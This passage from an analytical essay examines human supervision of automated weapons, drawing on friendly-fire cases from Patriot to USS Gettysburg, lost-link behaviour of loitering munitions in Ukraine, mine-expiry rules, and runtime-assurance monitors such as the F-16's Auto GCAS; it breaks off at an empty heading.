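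Patriot still did what the Army had sent it to do. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no Iraqi ballistic missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine missiles as destroyed. A rule that made crews hesitate over every target might have saved three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through to a crowded camp.

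The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley agreed in 2007 but was less hopeful ten years later, when he wrote that people are very poor at staying alert for long periods and at keeping track of a situation a machine is managing. He thought it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. He would still use automatic mode against a mass missile attack. For other uses, he wants crews who know from experience when the system fails, which requires longer training, harder practice cases and more years in the job.

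Hawley isn't a neutral witness. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and his later reports largely rest on the same investigation. But the British board and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with changes meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team again saw operators shoot down simulated friendly aircraft worryingly often, though they thought poor preparation of the test crews was partly to blame.

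### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Hawley also noticed that the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot never mentioned the case, although psychologists had discussed it widely.

The Vincennes had Aegis, a computer system that combines radar tracking with control of the ship's missiles. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the system's recorded data, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But people in the combat information centre told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

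The captain decided to fire a little under four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner hadn't answered its radio warnings. The inquiry suggested that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort what they read. Anyone who had reread the altitude and told the captain could have stopped the attack. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

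In this case the machine's altitude reading was correct, and the people checking it introduced the error. This weakens the assumption that a human check removes errors, but it doesn't show that an autonomous weapon would have done better, since its designers might have given it some other bad rule.

### Accidents with guns

In three other accidents, people had much less time, or had to act before the gun started firing.

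On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radars. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. A short burst from a Phalanx is over before a person can react, so the Jarrett's crew could have prevented the accident only by keeping the gun out of automatic mode while a friendly ship was in the line of fire.

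On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx in the Pacific when the gun hit an American A-6 aircraft that was towing the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range. As with the Tornado, a person could have prevented the accident by waiting. Once the gun had started firing, the officer would have had to notice that it was tracking the wrong object and stop it almost at once.

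The worst of the three accidents happened at the Lohatla training ground in South Africa on 12 October 2007, when an Oerlikon 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Early press reports suggested a computer fault and described an officer who tried and failed to stop the gun. Officials later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. If they were right, the gun did not select any targets, and Lohatla is poor evidence about autonomous weapons. The accident still shows that people standing next to a weapon may be unable to stop it, and that trying can put them in the line of fire.

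### Friendly fire since 2024

In the Red Sea on the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the second narrowly missed.

The Gettysburg had a full team in its combat information centre, and the captain decided to fire. The team believed the jets were anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had attacked the ships earlier that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy investigators' finding that the ship's IFF equipment and its data link with other units had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The people on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working that night, so they took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy. Some also thought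 all the friendly aircraft had landed.

The investigators nonetheless judged that the captain's decision was wrong given the information he had, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak backup for the captain and poor cohesion. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment. Since the accident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million on corrections to Aegis, part of it on that equipment.

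The events after the first launch are the most useful evidence about supervision. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain could have ordered a cease-fire but didn't for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg launched its second missile about a minute after the first. TWZ adds that people called for a cease-fire, but others ignored the calls or didn't hear them.

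In terms of the timing model, someone noticed quickly, but deciding and passing on the order took too long. The second crew survived, either through their own actions or by luck. They switched on their afterburners and saw the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

A more recent accident may not have involved a supervised air-defence weapon. On 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", but sources quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports a claim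 on Iranian state television that Iranian jets had caused the confusion by entering Kuwaiti airspace, but such a claim is weak evidence in wartime. The table omits this case because, if a pilot fired, it was an ordinary mistake in air combat.

| Accident | Who was supervising | What they believed | Time to intervene | Could they have stopped it? | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The battery's crew, who fired | A missile was attacking their radar | About a minute | Yes, by waiting | The missile hit; two died |
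| F-16, 2003 | Reportedly nobody | Not applicable | Unknown | Not while under cover | The pilot damaged the radar |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Two batteries and a command post | A ballistic missile was coming | Unpublished | Disputed | The missile hit; one died |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The ship's captain and combat team | A fighter was attacking | Just under four minutes | Yes, by rereading the altitude | The missiles hit; 290 died |
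| USS Missouri, 1991 | The Jarrett's crew | Missiles were attacking | The length of a burst | Only beforehand | The burst ended; nobody died |
| A-6, 1996 | The officer who ordered fire | The aircraft was clear of the gun | Until the order | Yes, by waiting | The gun hit the aircraft; both crew survived |
| Lohatla, 2007 | The gun's crew | Disputed | Probably seconds | Apparently not | The firing stopped; nine died |
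| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's captain and combat team | Houthi missiles were attacking | About a minute before the second launch | Yes, at least the second | One missile hit, one missed; nobody died |

A shortage of time alone explains few of these accidents. In the Tornado, Iran Air, A-6 and Gettysburg cases, somebody could have prevented at least one attack by waiting, checking or speaking up, but didn't see a reason to, or couldn't get others to listen. People were already watching in all four, so an order to watch continuously would have changed little. A person also decided to fire in each, so these four cases are better evidence about human judgement under pressure than about how well a supervisor can restrain a weapon that acts by itself. The Missouri accident is closer to the latter situation, and its supervisor had almost no time to intervene.

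### The accidents that didn't happen

All the cases in the table became known because something went wrong. If an officer spots a mislabelled aircraft and stops the weapon, there is no crash or death to prompt an inquiry, and the intervention may never become public.

Some successful interventions have still come to light, such as the F-15E crew steering their bomb away from a church in 1999. In 2003, pilots who found Patriot radars locked on to them manoeuvred and called an airborne command aircraft to get the lock broken, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, which quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth. This worked because the pilots knew they were friendly and the battery's crew didn't. In the Red Sea in 2024, the Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 but didn't fire at it. That may also have been a successful intervention, but the published accounts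 don't explain why the ship held its fire.

To work out supervisors' success rate, we would need to know how many wrong attacks they stopped as well as how many they let through. Suppose they let two through in a war. If they stopped two others, their success rate was 50 per cent, and if they stopped 198, it was 99 per cent. The published record of accidents would look the same in both cases.

There may have been many near misses in 2003. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported for a Texas television station that Patriot had produced hundreds of false missile tracks that the Army had not acknowledged. If so, nearly all of them ended without a launch. Alert crews may have prevented the launches, but the false tracks may also have vanished before anyone had to act, or appeared where Patriot had no reason to fire. Each explanation implies a different success rate for the supervisors.

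Unrecorded near misses can also mislead the armed forces. Hawley heard anecdotes of close calls with friendly aircraft while the Patriot was in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. None ended in a shootdown, and the Army came home more confident in the system and cut its crews' training.

Tests are probably the best place to measure how often operators intervene correctly, because the testers know which aircraft are friendly and can count both the wrong and the correct attacks that operators stop. Hawley describes friendly-fire errors in the 2006 test as "all-too-frequent" but gives no number.

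## Weapons that operate out of contact with their operators

The crews of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx work close to the weapons they supervise. The supervisor of a loitering munition may be 100 kilometres away, connected to it only by radio. The munition may search for hours, which gives the supervisor plenty of time to think, but if the link fails, even an alert supervisor can no longer monitor the munition or stop it.

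### Why links fail

*Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the link between weapon and operator as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed weapons share. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it.

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with noise. As a drone approaches its target, it moves away from its operator and towards the jammers that protect the target. Signal strength falls roughly with the square of distance, so if the operator is 20 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the jammer's signal arrives about 400 times as strong. Directional antennas and changing frequency help, but the link still tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the operator most needs it. The operator may lose the live video before losing the ability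 to abort, because video needs far more data than an abort order.

The horizon formula for a ship's radar also gives a rough limit on the range of a direct radio link. If the operator's antenna stands 9 metres high and the drone is 50 kilometres away over flat ground, the drone has to stay above about 84 metres to remain in contact. If it dives at 40 metres per second, the operator loses contact about two seconds before impact, or earlier if a hill or a block of flats is in the way. Flying higher keeps the link open but makes the drone easier for enemy radar to detect.

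A satellite link can keep a drone connected to its operator beyond the horizon, but the link can fail when the drone dives. The Hornet attack drone uses a Starlink terminal, and its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* summarises the interview in which he described the problem.

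Seawater absorbs most radio signals within a few metres. Sound travels further, but at only about 1,500 metres per second, so an order to a submersible 30 kilometres away takes 20 seconds to arrive. Over that distance, an acoustic link also carries too little data for live video. The submersible can raise an antenna above the surface, but that may reveal its position.

A commander may also keep radio silence to avoid detection, but a weapon that isn't transmitting can still receive signals. Headquarters could broadcast an order to call off the attack if it learned from another source that circumstances had changed. But with no transmissions from the weapon, headquarters wouldn't learn from it that it had made a mistake.

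### The Harpy and the Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two closely related loitering munitions, only one of which needs an operator to attack. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes the other, the radar-hunting Harpy, as fully autonomous and "fire and forget", and IAI advertises that users can launch it without knowing where the target is.

The Harop has a camera in place of the Harpy's radar seeker, and a person directs its attack. According to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), it uses the same launch canisters and control shelter as the Harpy, shares most of its training, and has a two-way data link with a range of about 200 kilometres. FlightGlobal describes a satellite link that lets the operator choose targets for as long as the Harop is in the air.

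The Harpy would detect only the radar in a hospital yard, but the Harop's operator could also see the ambulances and abort. An IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* says the main benefit of adding a human is that the operator decides when to attack and when to abort, which greatly reduces harm to bystanders.

The Harop doesn't need continuous supervision to provide this benefit. While it flies to its search area and circles there, the operator checks its position and status only periodically. If several are in the air, he can pick one to search for a target and attack it. Nobody has to watch the others constantly, provided that they can't attack without him.

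To maintain the link, the operator needs a satellite or has to stay within range, and the enemy can jam the signal. Human direction also slows the attack. If one operator needs four minutes for each target, he needs 40 minutes to attack ten targets with ten Harops, whereas ten Harpies could dive at ten radars in the same minute. An enemy who switches a radar on briefly and then moves it may escape the Harop.

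Most of what outsiders know about how people control these weapons comes from the company that sells them. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) claims that the munition "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". Immunity to jamming of GNSS (satellite navigation, such as GPS) helps the Harop work out where it is, but doesn't keep its link to the operator open. IAI doesn't explain in the brochure what the Harop does if the link fails.

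A smaller IAI munition carries both kinds of seeker and can operate either under human control or fully autonomously. An army can therefore buy a weapon that has a communications link and choose not to use the link.

### Ukraine: finishing an attack after the signal is gone

By 2026, drones were carrying out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Each side jams the other's links, and operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have target lock, a function described in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. A person finds a target, chooses it and marks it for the drone's camera. The software then follows the target and can complete the attack if jamming cuts the video or the command link.

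Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, normally works in a similar way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025. The Molniya's software tracks contrast and movement without recognising what kind of object it is following, so if the chosen truck drove behind a bus, the drone might follow the bus. An operator without a signal couldn't correct it. But, as with a homing missile, little time usually passes between a person choosing the target and the strike.

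A fibre-optic cable lets the operator stay in contact until impact, since radio jamming doesn't affect it. But its weight leaves less capacity for explosives and shortens the flight. Onboard guidance avoids the added weight, but the operator can't supervise the end of the flight.

Ukrainian accounts differ on how much people still decide. Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield relies heavily on human control, and UNIAN reports that people mostly choose the targets. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says operators guide a drone to an area, where it searches for a target by itself if contact is lost. He warns that if a drone flies 200 kilometres on its own, an error could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

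Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, went further in remarks reported by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. He said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He and Zhluktenko may both be right if Fedorov is describing exceptions to the ordinary practice that Zhluktenko describes.

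Jamming can also remove human control without stopping the attack. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote on 2 December 2026 that the defences around Kyiv blocked both satellite navigation and radio control of Russia's long-range Shahed drones. He said Shaheds with autonomous guidance still got through and struck the city practically "at random". He gave no figures for what they hit, so this is an official's impression.

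### What the V2U wreckage shows

The V2U, a small Russian loitering munition, is one of the best-documented candidates for a weapon that chooses its own targets while out of contact with its operators. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service announced that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated the claim as unconfirmed.

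Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* described a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile carrier, and UNITED24 Media reported that Russian operators could use that connection to fly the drone manually. The Institute for the Study of War wrote the same month that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying targets, and generally needed some communication with that person.

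Later wreckage gave stronger evidence. According to CSIS, V2Us that came down in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. If that is right, nobody could have supervised the later drones once they were in the air.

A missing modem doesn't show who chose the target, because a drone without one could fly to fixed coordinates. CSIS also relies on the V2U's onboard computer, built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, and on reports that it runs YOLOv5, a program that detects objects in images. The computer alone proves little because the drone also needs one to navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, so target-recognition software is better evidence.

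Reports of how V2Us behave in flight are weaker still. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly detected a group of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that they chose their own targets and acted as a group. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven.

*Defining Autonomy* states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on the weapon itself, but also that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if they apply different standards. CSIS expects a weapon with end-to-end autonomy to receive a goal and work out the rest, including its route, its target and how to strike. The V2U may fall short of that because people still give it a planned mission, but it can still be fully autonomous in the Pentagon's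 sense, which covers only selecting and engaging targets.

Whether a weapon is supervised depends on the Pentagon's narrower test and on whether the weapon has a link to its operator. No one can control a drone without a modem, whether it is crude or sophisticated. CSIS's study of Russia says Russia has "likely" fielded such a weapon, and the evidence supports that wording better than the unqualified statement in *Defining Autonomy*.

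### The Zaporizhzhia filling station

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone with a Jetson Orin module exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officers and experts who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to the filling station and that software had chosen the exact target on the final approach. Tom's Hardware adds that the drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit a wall above sheltering people. It was one of about six drones flying together, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them.

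Investigators found no remote-control antennas on the drones. The recovered modules were not encrypted, so investigators could read code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to attack, which is better evidence than the module alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, though, and Nvidia confirmed only that the modules in the photographs were its own. According to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, the officials inferred that the drone was most likely aiming for propane tanks.

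*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the term "fully autonomous" for a drone that people had sent to a particular filling station. Supervision protects civilians only from harm that the supervisor is willing to prevent. A supervisor with live video could have aborted the attack when he saw people below, if he wanted to spare them. But he might instead have seen the wall in time to steer round it and into the propane tanks.

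Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a co-author of *Defining Autonomy*, called these the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with autonomous targeting. CSIS's study of Russia also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, but this doesn't necessarily contradict her statement, because casualties can include the wounded.

People in Zaporizhzhia have since put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may protect the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise one may attack something else, and no operator will be watching to notice the mistake.

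### When the link drops

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when it loses contact and how long an interruption must last to count as a loss. A weapon that reacts after one second will abandon many attacks because of brief interruptions, but if it waits 30 seconds, a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour travels 1.25 kilometres with nobody in control.

| Response | Where it makes most sense | Main danger |
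|---|---|---|
| Continue | A person has chosen the target and impact is seconds away | Nobody can call off the attack if civilians appear, and a weapon that is still searching may choose them |
| Return | The weapon has enough fuel and can find its way | It carries a live warhead back over its own side and may lead the enemy to the launch site |
| Circle | The interruption will probably be short | It uses up fuel and gives the enemy time to shoot it down |
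| Self-destruct | There is nobody below | Fragments fall on whoever is there, and the enemy can destroy the weapon by jamming it |

Armies have a strong reason to prefer weapons that continue an attack after losing contact with their operators. If jamming breaks the link in six attacks out of ten, a weapon that aborts whenever this happens completes at most four, and the enemy has more reason to buy jammers.

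The alternatives are often impractical as well. The Molniya-2 can fly about 80 kilometres, so if it loses contact 60 kilometres out, it can't get home. A circling drone will eventually run out of power, so designers still have to decide where it should come down.

A safer design would make the drone's response to a lost link depend on what the operator has already decided. If he has chosen a target and the drone is in its final dive, it continues. If he hasn't chosen one, it waits for the link to return and, if it doesn't, comes down in an area its users have selected as empty. The operator also has to know which response is active. If he expects the weapon to circle and it attacks instead, he has lost track of its mode, as the Patriot tactical director did in Hawley's account.

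### Would a duty to supervise ban these weapons?

If states required a person to watch every autonomous weapon continuously and be able to stop it, nobody could lawfully use the Harpy as IAI describes it, or a V2U without a modem. The rule would allow the Harop as long as it couldn't attack without its operator. The rule probably wouldn't cover target lock, because a person has already chosen the target.

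If a weapon can work with or without a link, the duty of continuous supervision would let armies use its autonomous mode only within reliable radio range or against an enemy with few jammers. Near the front in Ukraine, this restriction would come close to a ban, and the enemy could tighten it by jamming more.

The military argument against requiring continuous human supervision is that an army can't accept the rule if its enemy doesn't. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement. CSIS also reports that a typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, so keeping a person on every weapon requires a lot of personnel.

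This case is weaker than it first appears, because an army that mainly wants its attacks to survive jamming can use target lock without letting the weapon choose its targets. CSIS itself recommends that the United States experiment with autonomy in military training and exercises, which doesn't require releasing unsupervised weapons among civilians. The military argument is strongest for targets that nobody can locate in advance and no communications link can reach, such as a mobile radar deep in enemy territory. Giving up weapons like the Harpy would leave some of those radars intact, and aircrew might die as a result.

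The humanitarian position is that loss of contact is a reason not to attack. Antena 3 reports critics' argument that without human intervention drones may be more likely to make mistakes or break the laws of war, for example by failing to tell civilians from combatants. The ICRC's view that supervision and the ability to deactivate are minimum requirements supports the same position. Civilians are entitled to the same protection when an enemy jams the link, and an army that removes the modem from its own drone cannot reasonably blame the enemy for its inability to intervene.

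This answer is most persuasive in a city, and much less persuasive for a Harpy searching for warship radars far out at sea, where there may be few civilians to protect. A duty that varied by location could allow the Harpy at sea but forbid it over Zaporizhzhia. Its users would then rely on limits on the search's area and duration, and would have to be confident that no civilian ship with a similar radar would enter the area during the hours-long search.

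A duty to keep a working link would be easier to check than many rules about software, because investigators can look for a modem in the wreckage. But finding one would show only that someone could have been watching.

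## Limits built into the weapon as a substitute for a human watcher

Users who can't reach a weapon after launch can still set limits beforehand on what it can do. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, supports such limits but argues that human input at earlier stages can't substitute for control during a specific attack. Those who would use limits instead of a human watcher can reply that a timer works without a radio link and doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive. Whether a limit can replace a watcher depends on which faults it can contain.

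### What each limit contains and what it misses

Suppose a drone carries four small missiles and searches farmland for armoured vehicles.

A drone's users can restrict it to an area by loading a boundary into its computer, which compares the drone's position with the boundary and blocks any attack outside it. If a fault sends the drone into the next town, this prevents an attack there. The restriction does not prevent mistakes inside the boundary, and it depends on an accurate position. If the enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift the drone's calculated position by 5 kilometres, the check can work correctly and still allow an attack up to 5 kilometres outside the area. A second method of navigation, such as matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground, would reveal the discrepancy.

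A limit on duration needs only a clock or a small battery. It ends any fault that is still going when time runs out, and it leaves less time for circumstances to change. But it can't prevent anything that goes wrong before then. A stricter version stops a drone from attacking unless an operator renews its permission every 15 minutes. The operator can check the area again before each renewal, and if he falls asleep or loses the link, the attacks stop when the current permission expires.

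A limit on target type allows the drone to attack only what matches a stored description, such as a vehicle with tracks and a turret. This should keep it from attacking houses and pedestrians. The limit fails if the wrong object fits the description, as when Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. It also fails if the right object is in the wrong place, like the radar in the hospital yard. A narrower description produces fewer false matches, but the drone then misses more real targets, and the enemy can avoid a match by changing a vehicle's outline with netting or scrap metal.

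Capping the number of attacks limits the damage from a repeated error. If 20 faulty drones each attack once a minute and their crew takes three minutes to stop them, they make 60 wrong attacks. If each drone needs approval for every attack after its first, the total can't exceed 20, however slow the crew is. The cap doesn't prevent any drone's first wrong attack, and it makes no difference for a single-use weapon like the Harpy. An enemy can also use up the permitted attacks with cheap decoys.

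Automatic shutdown switches the drone off when something measurable goes wrong, for example when two sensors disagree or a self-test fails. It detects a dead camera but not software that mislabels a bus with high confidence, because every measurement still looks normal.

The most dependable limits are physical, because a boundary stored in the targeting software can fail when the software does. For example, a drone that runs out of fuel comes down regardless of its software.

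### Mines that must expire

States have already written limits of this kind into a treaty. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts the use of mines on land, including anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or fired from artillery. Nobody can fence off such a minefield beforehand or watch every mine in it, so the protocol requires each of these mines to have two mechanisms to destroy or disable it.

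The first mechanism destroys the mine. Manufacturers must design and build the mines so that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a backup that makes the mine inert when a part it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could fail to self-destruct within 30 days, but no more than ten should still work after 120 days.

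The backup, self-deactivation, is the better model for autonomous weapons. A self-destruct mechanism can fail to act at the right moment, but a limit that relies on a battery running down needs no working electronics. The protocol also forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-tampering device that can keep working after the mine stops working. A drone would need a similar rule, because switching off its targeting software doesn't make its warhead safe to touch.

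The protocol is a weaker precedent for leaving weapons unwatched. Its percentages are design standards, and a state could declare that it would defer applying them to older stocks for up to nine years. More importantly, the time limit restricts how long a mine is dangerous but not whom it kills. A mine that self-destructs on the thirtieth day can still kill a child who steps on it before then.

The protocol also lets an army lay by hand anti-personnel mines that lack these mechanisms, but only inside a marked area that is monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or something similar. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility. For mines that throw their fragments in one direction, it can do without the marking and fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them is close by and soldiers are monitoring the area.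 Expiry and monitoring are thus alternatives under the protocol, at least for mines laid by hand. However, the soldiers are there to keep civilians away from the mines, not to stop a mine that malfunctions.

### A simple monitor for a complicated controller

To keep a drone inside its boundary, engineers need a system that checks its behaviour while it flies, which a timer can't do. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes each action. A monitor works out whether that action would lead to a breach of a safety rule, and if so, a backup controller takes over.

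With this design, engineers can verify the monitor and the backup instead of proving that the primary controller is safe. The monitor and the backup can stay simple however complicated the primary controller becomes. The Boeing 777 applies the same idea, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main flight controller delivers highly optimised performance, while a second one, based on the control rules of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

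The monitor has to act before the boundary, and physics determines how long before. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. If the car is *d* metres away and can brake at *a* metres per second squared, its highest safe speed is

√(2 × a × d)

A car 20 metres from a wall, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second squared, can stop in time only if it is going no faster than about 18 metres per second. A faster car hasn't broken any rule yet, but it will hit the wall whatever the monitor does. A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so its backup might be to fly in a circle. At 50 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the circle has a radius of 250 metres. A drone flying straight at its boundary therefore has to start turning 250 metres away, plus a margin for wind and errors in its position.

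The method therefore needs a safe action to switch to. Engineers used to have to prove in advance that the backup was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. In one case study, neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s.

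For an attack, the safe action is usually not to fire, and the monitor has to choose it before the missile leaves the rail.

### The F-16 that pulled itself up

The best-tested example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which US F-16 fighters have carried since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls it up.

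In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover, as the F-16 passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and saved the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student later met members of the squadron that had tested the system (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

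The instructor noticed the dive first, and his first call came a few seconds before the automatic recovery, so the incident doesn't prove that machines react faster than watchers. But he could intervene only by talking to the other pilot, who was unconscious. With a switch that pulled the other aircraft up, he might have ended the dive sooner.

The system acts late on purpose. Its developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study to find out how late was acceptable, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers then counted an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Armed forces would no doubt switch off a weapon's monitor too if it kept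 blocking good attacks.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system, but their counts are more useful than most evidence about human supervisors because the system's requirements include recording every activation, whereas an officer who stops a gun in time may leave no public trace. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, which describes its capability rather than its record. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot fatalities to such accidents.

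The ground is unusually easy to avoid, though, because it is mapped, it doesn't move, and no enemy disguises it. An area limit or a cap on attacks has some of the same advantages, because a monitor only has to compare a position with a boundary or count attacks. *Certified Control* sets two conditions for trusting a monitor: engineers must isolate it properly, and its check must be sufficient to ensure safety. For the rule "do not attack civilians", a monitor that can check only position, time and number fails the second condition. To check whether a person is a civilian, a monitor would need to solve the same recognition problem as the main targeting system, so it would no longer be simple and would be just as hard to verify.

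### Who checks the monitor

A faulty monitor can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. The system's developers therefore added checks. Hobbs and colleagues describe software that looks for missing "heartbeat" signals from components and readings outside a plausible range. If a supporting system has failed, Auto GCAS doesn't activate.

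A monitor that withdraws when its sensors fail is sensible for an F-16, because the pilot is still there. On a weapon that nobody is watching, the same design would leave the main controller with no check, so the weapon would have to stop attacking instead. A searching drone can do that, but a ship under fire can't easily do without its gun.

Extra safeguards can also conflict with each other. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, one design avoids the ground first, even if that takes the aircraft across the boundary. UNIDIR argues more generally that backup systems can cause accidents because they add parts and hidden interactions. People may also take more risks because they think the backup will protect them. A commander who trusts a drone's boundary might send it closer to a village than he would without one.

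Engineers can address this problem by keeping the last safeguard so simple that it hardly needs checking, like the mine's battery, but not by adding a monitor for every monitor. The guarantees of runtime assurance also hold only to the extent that the engineers' model matches the real machine, and Hobbs and colleagues say engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### What trading firms learned at machine speed

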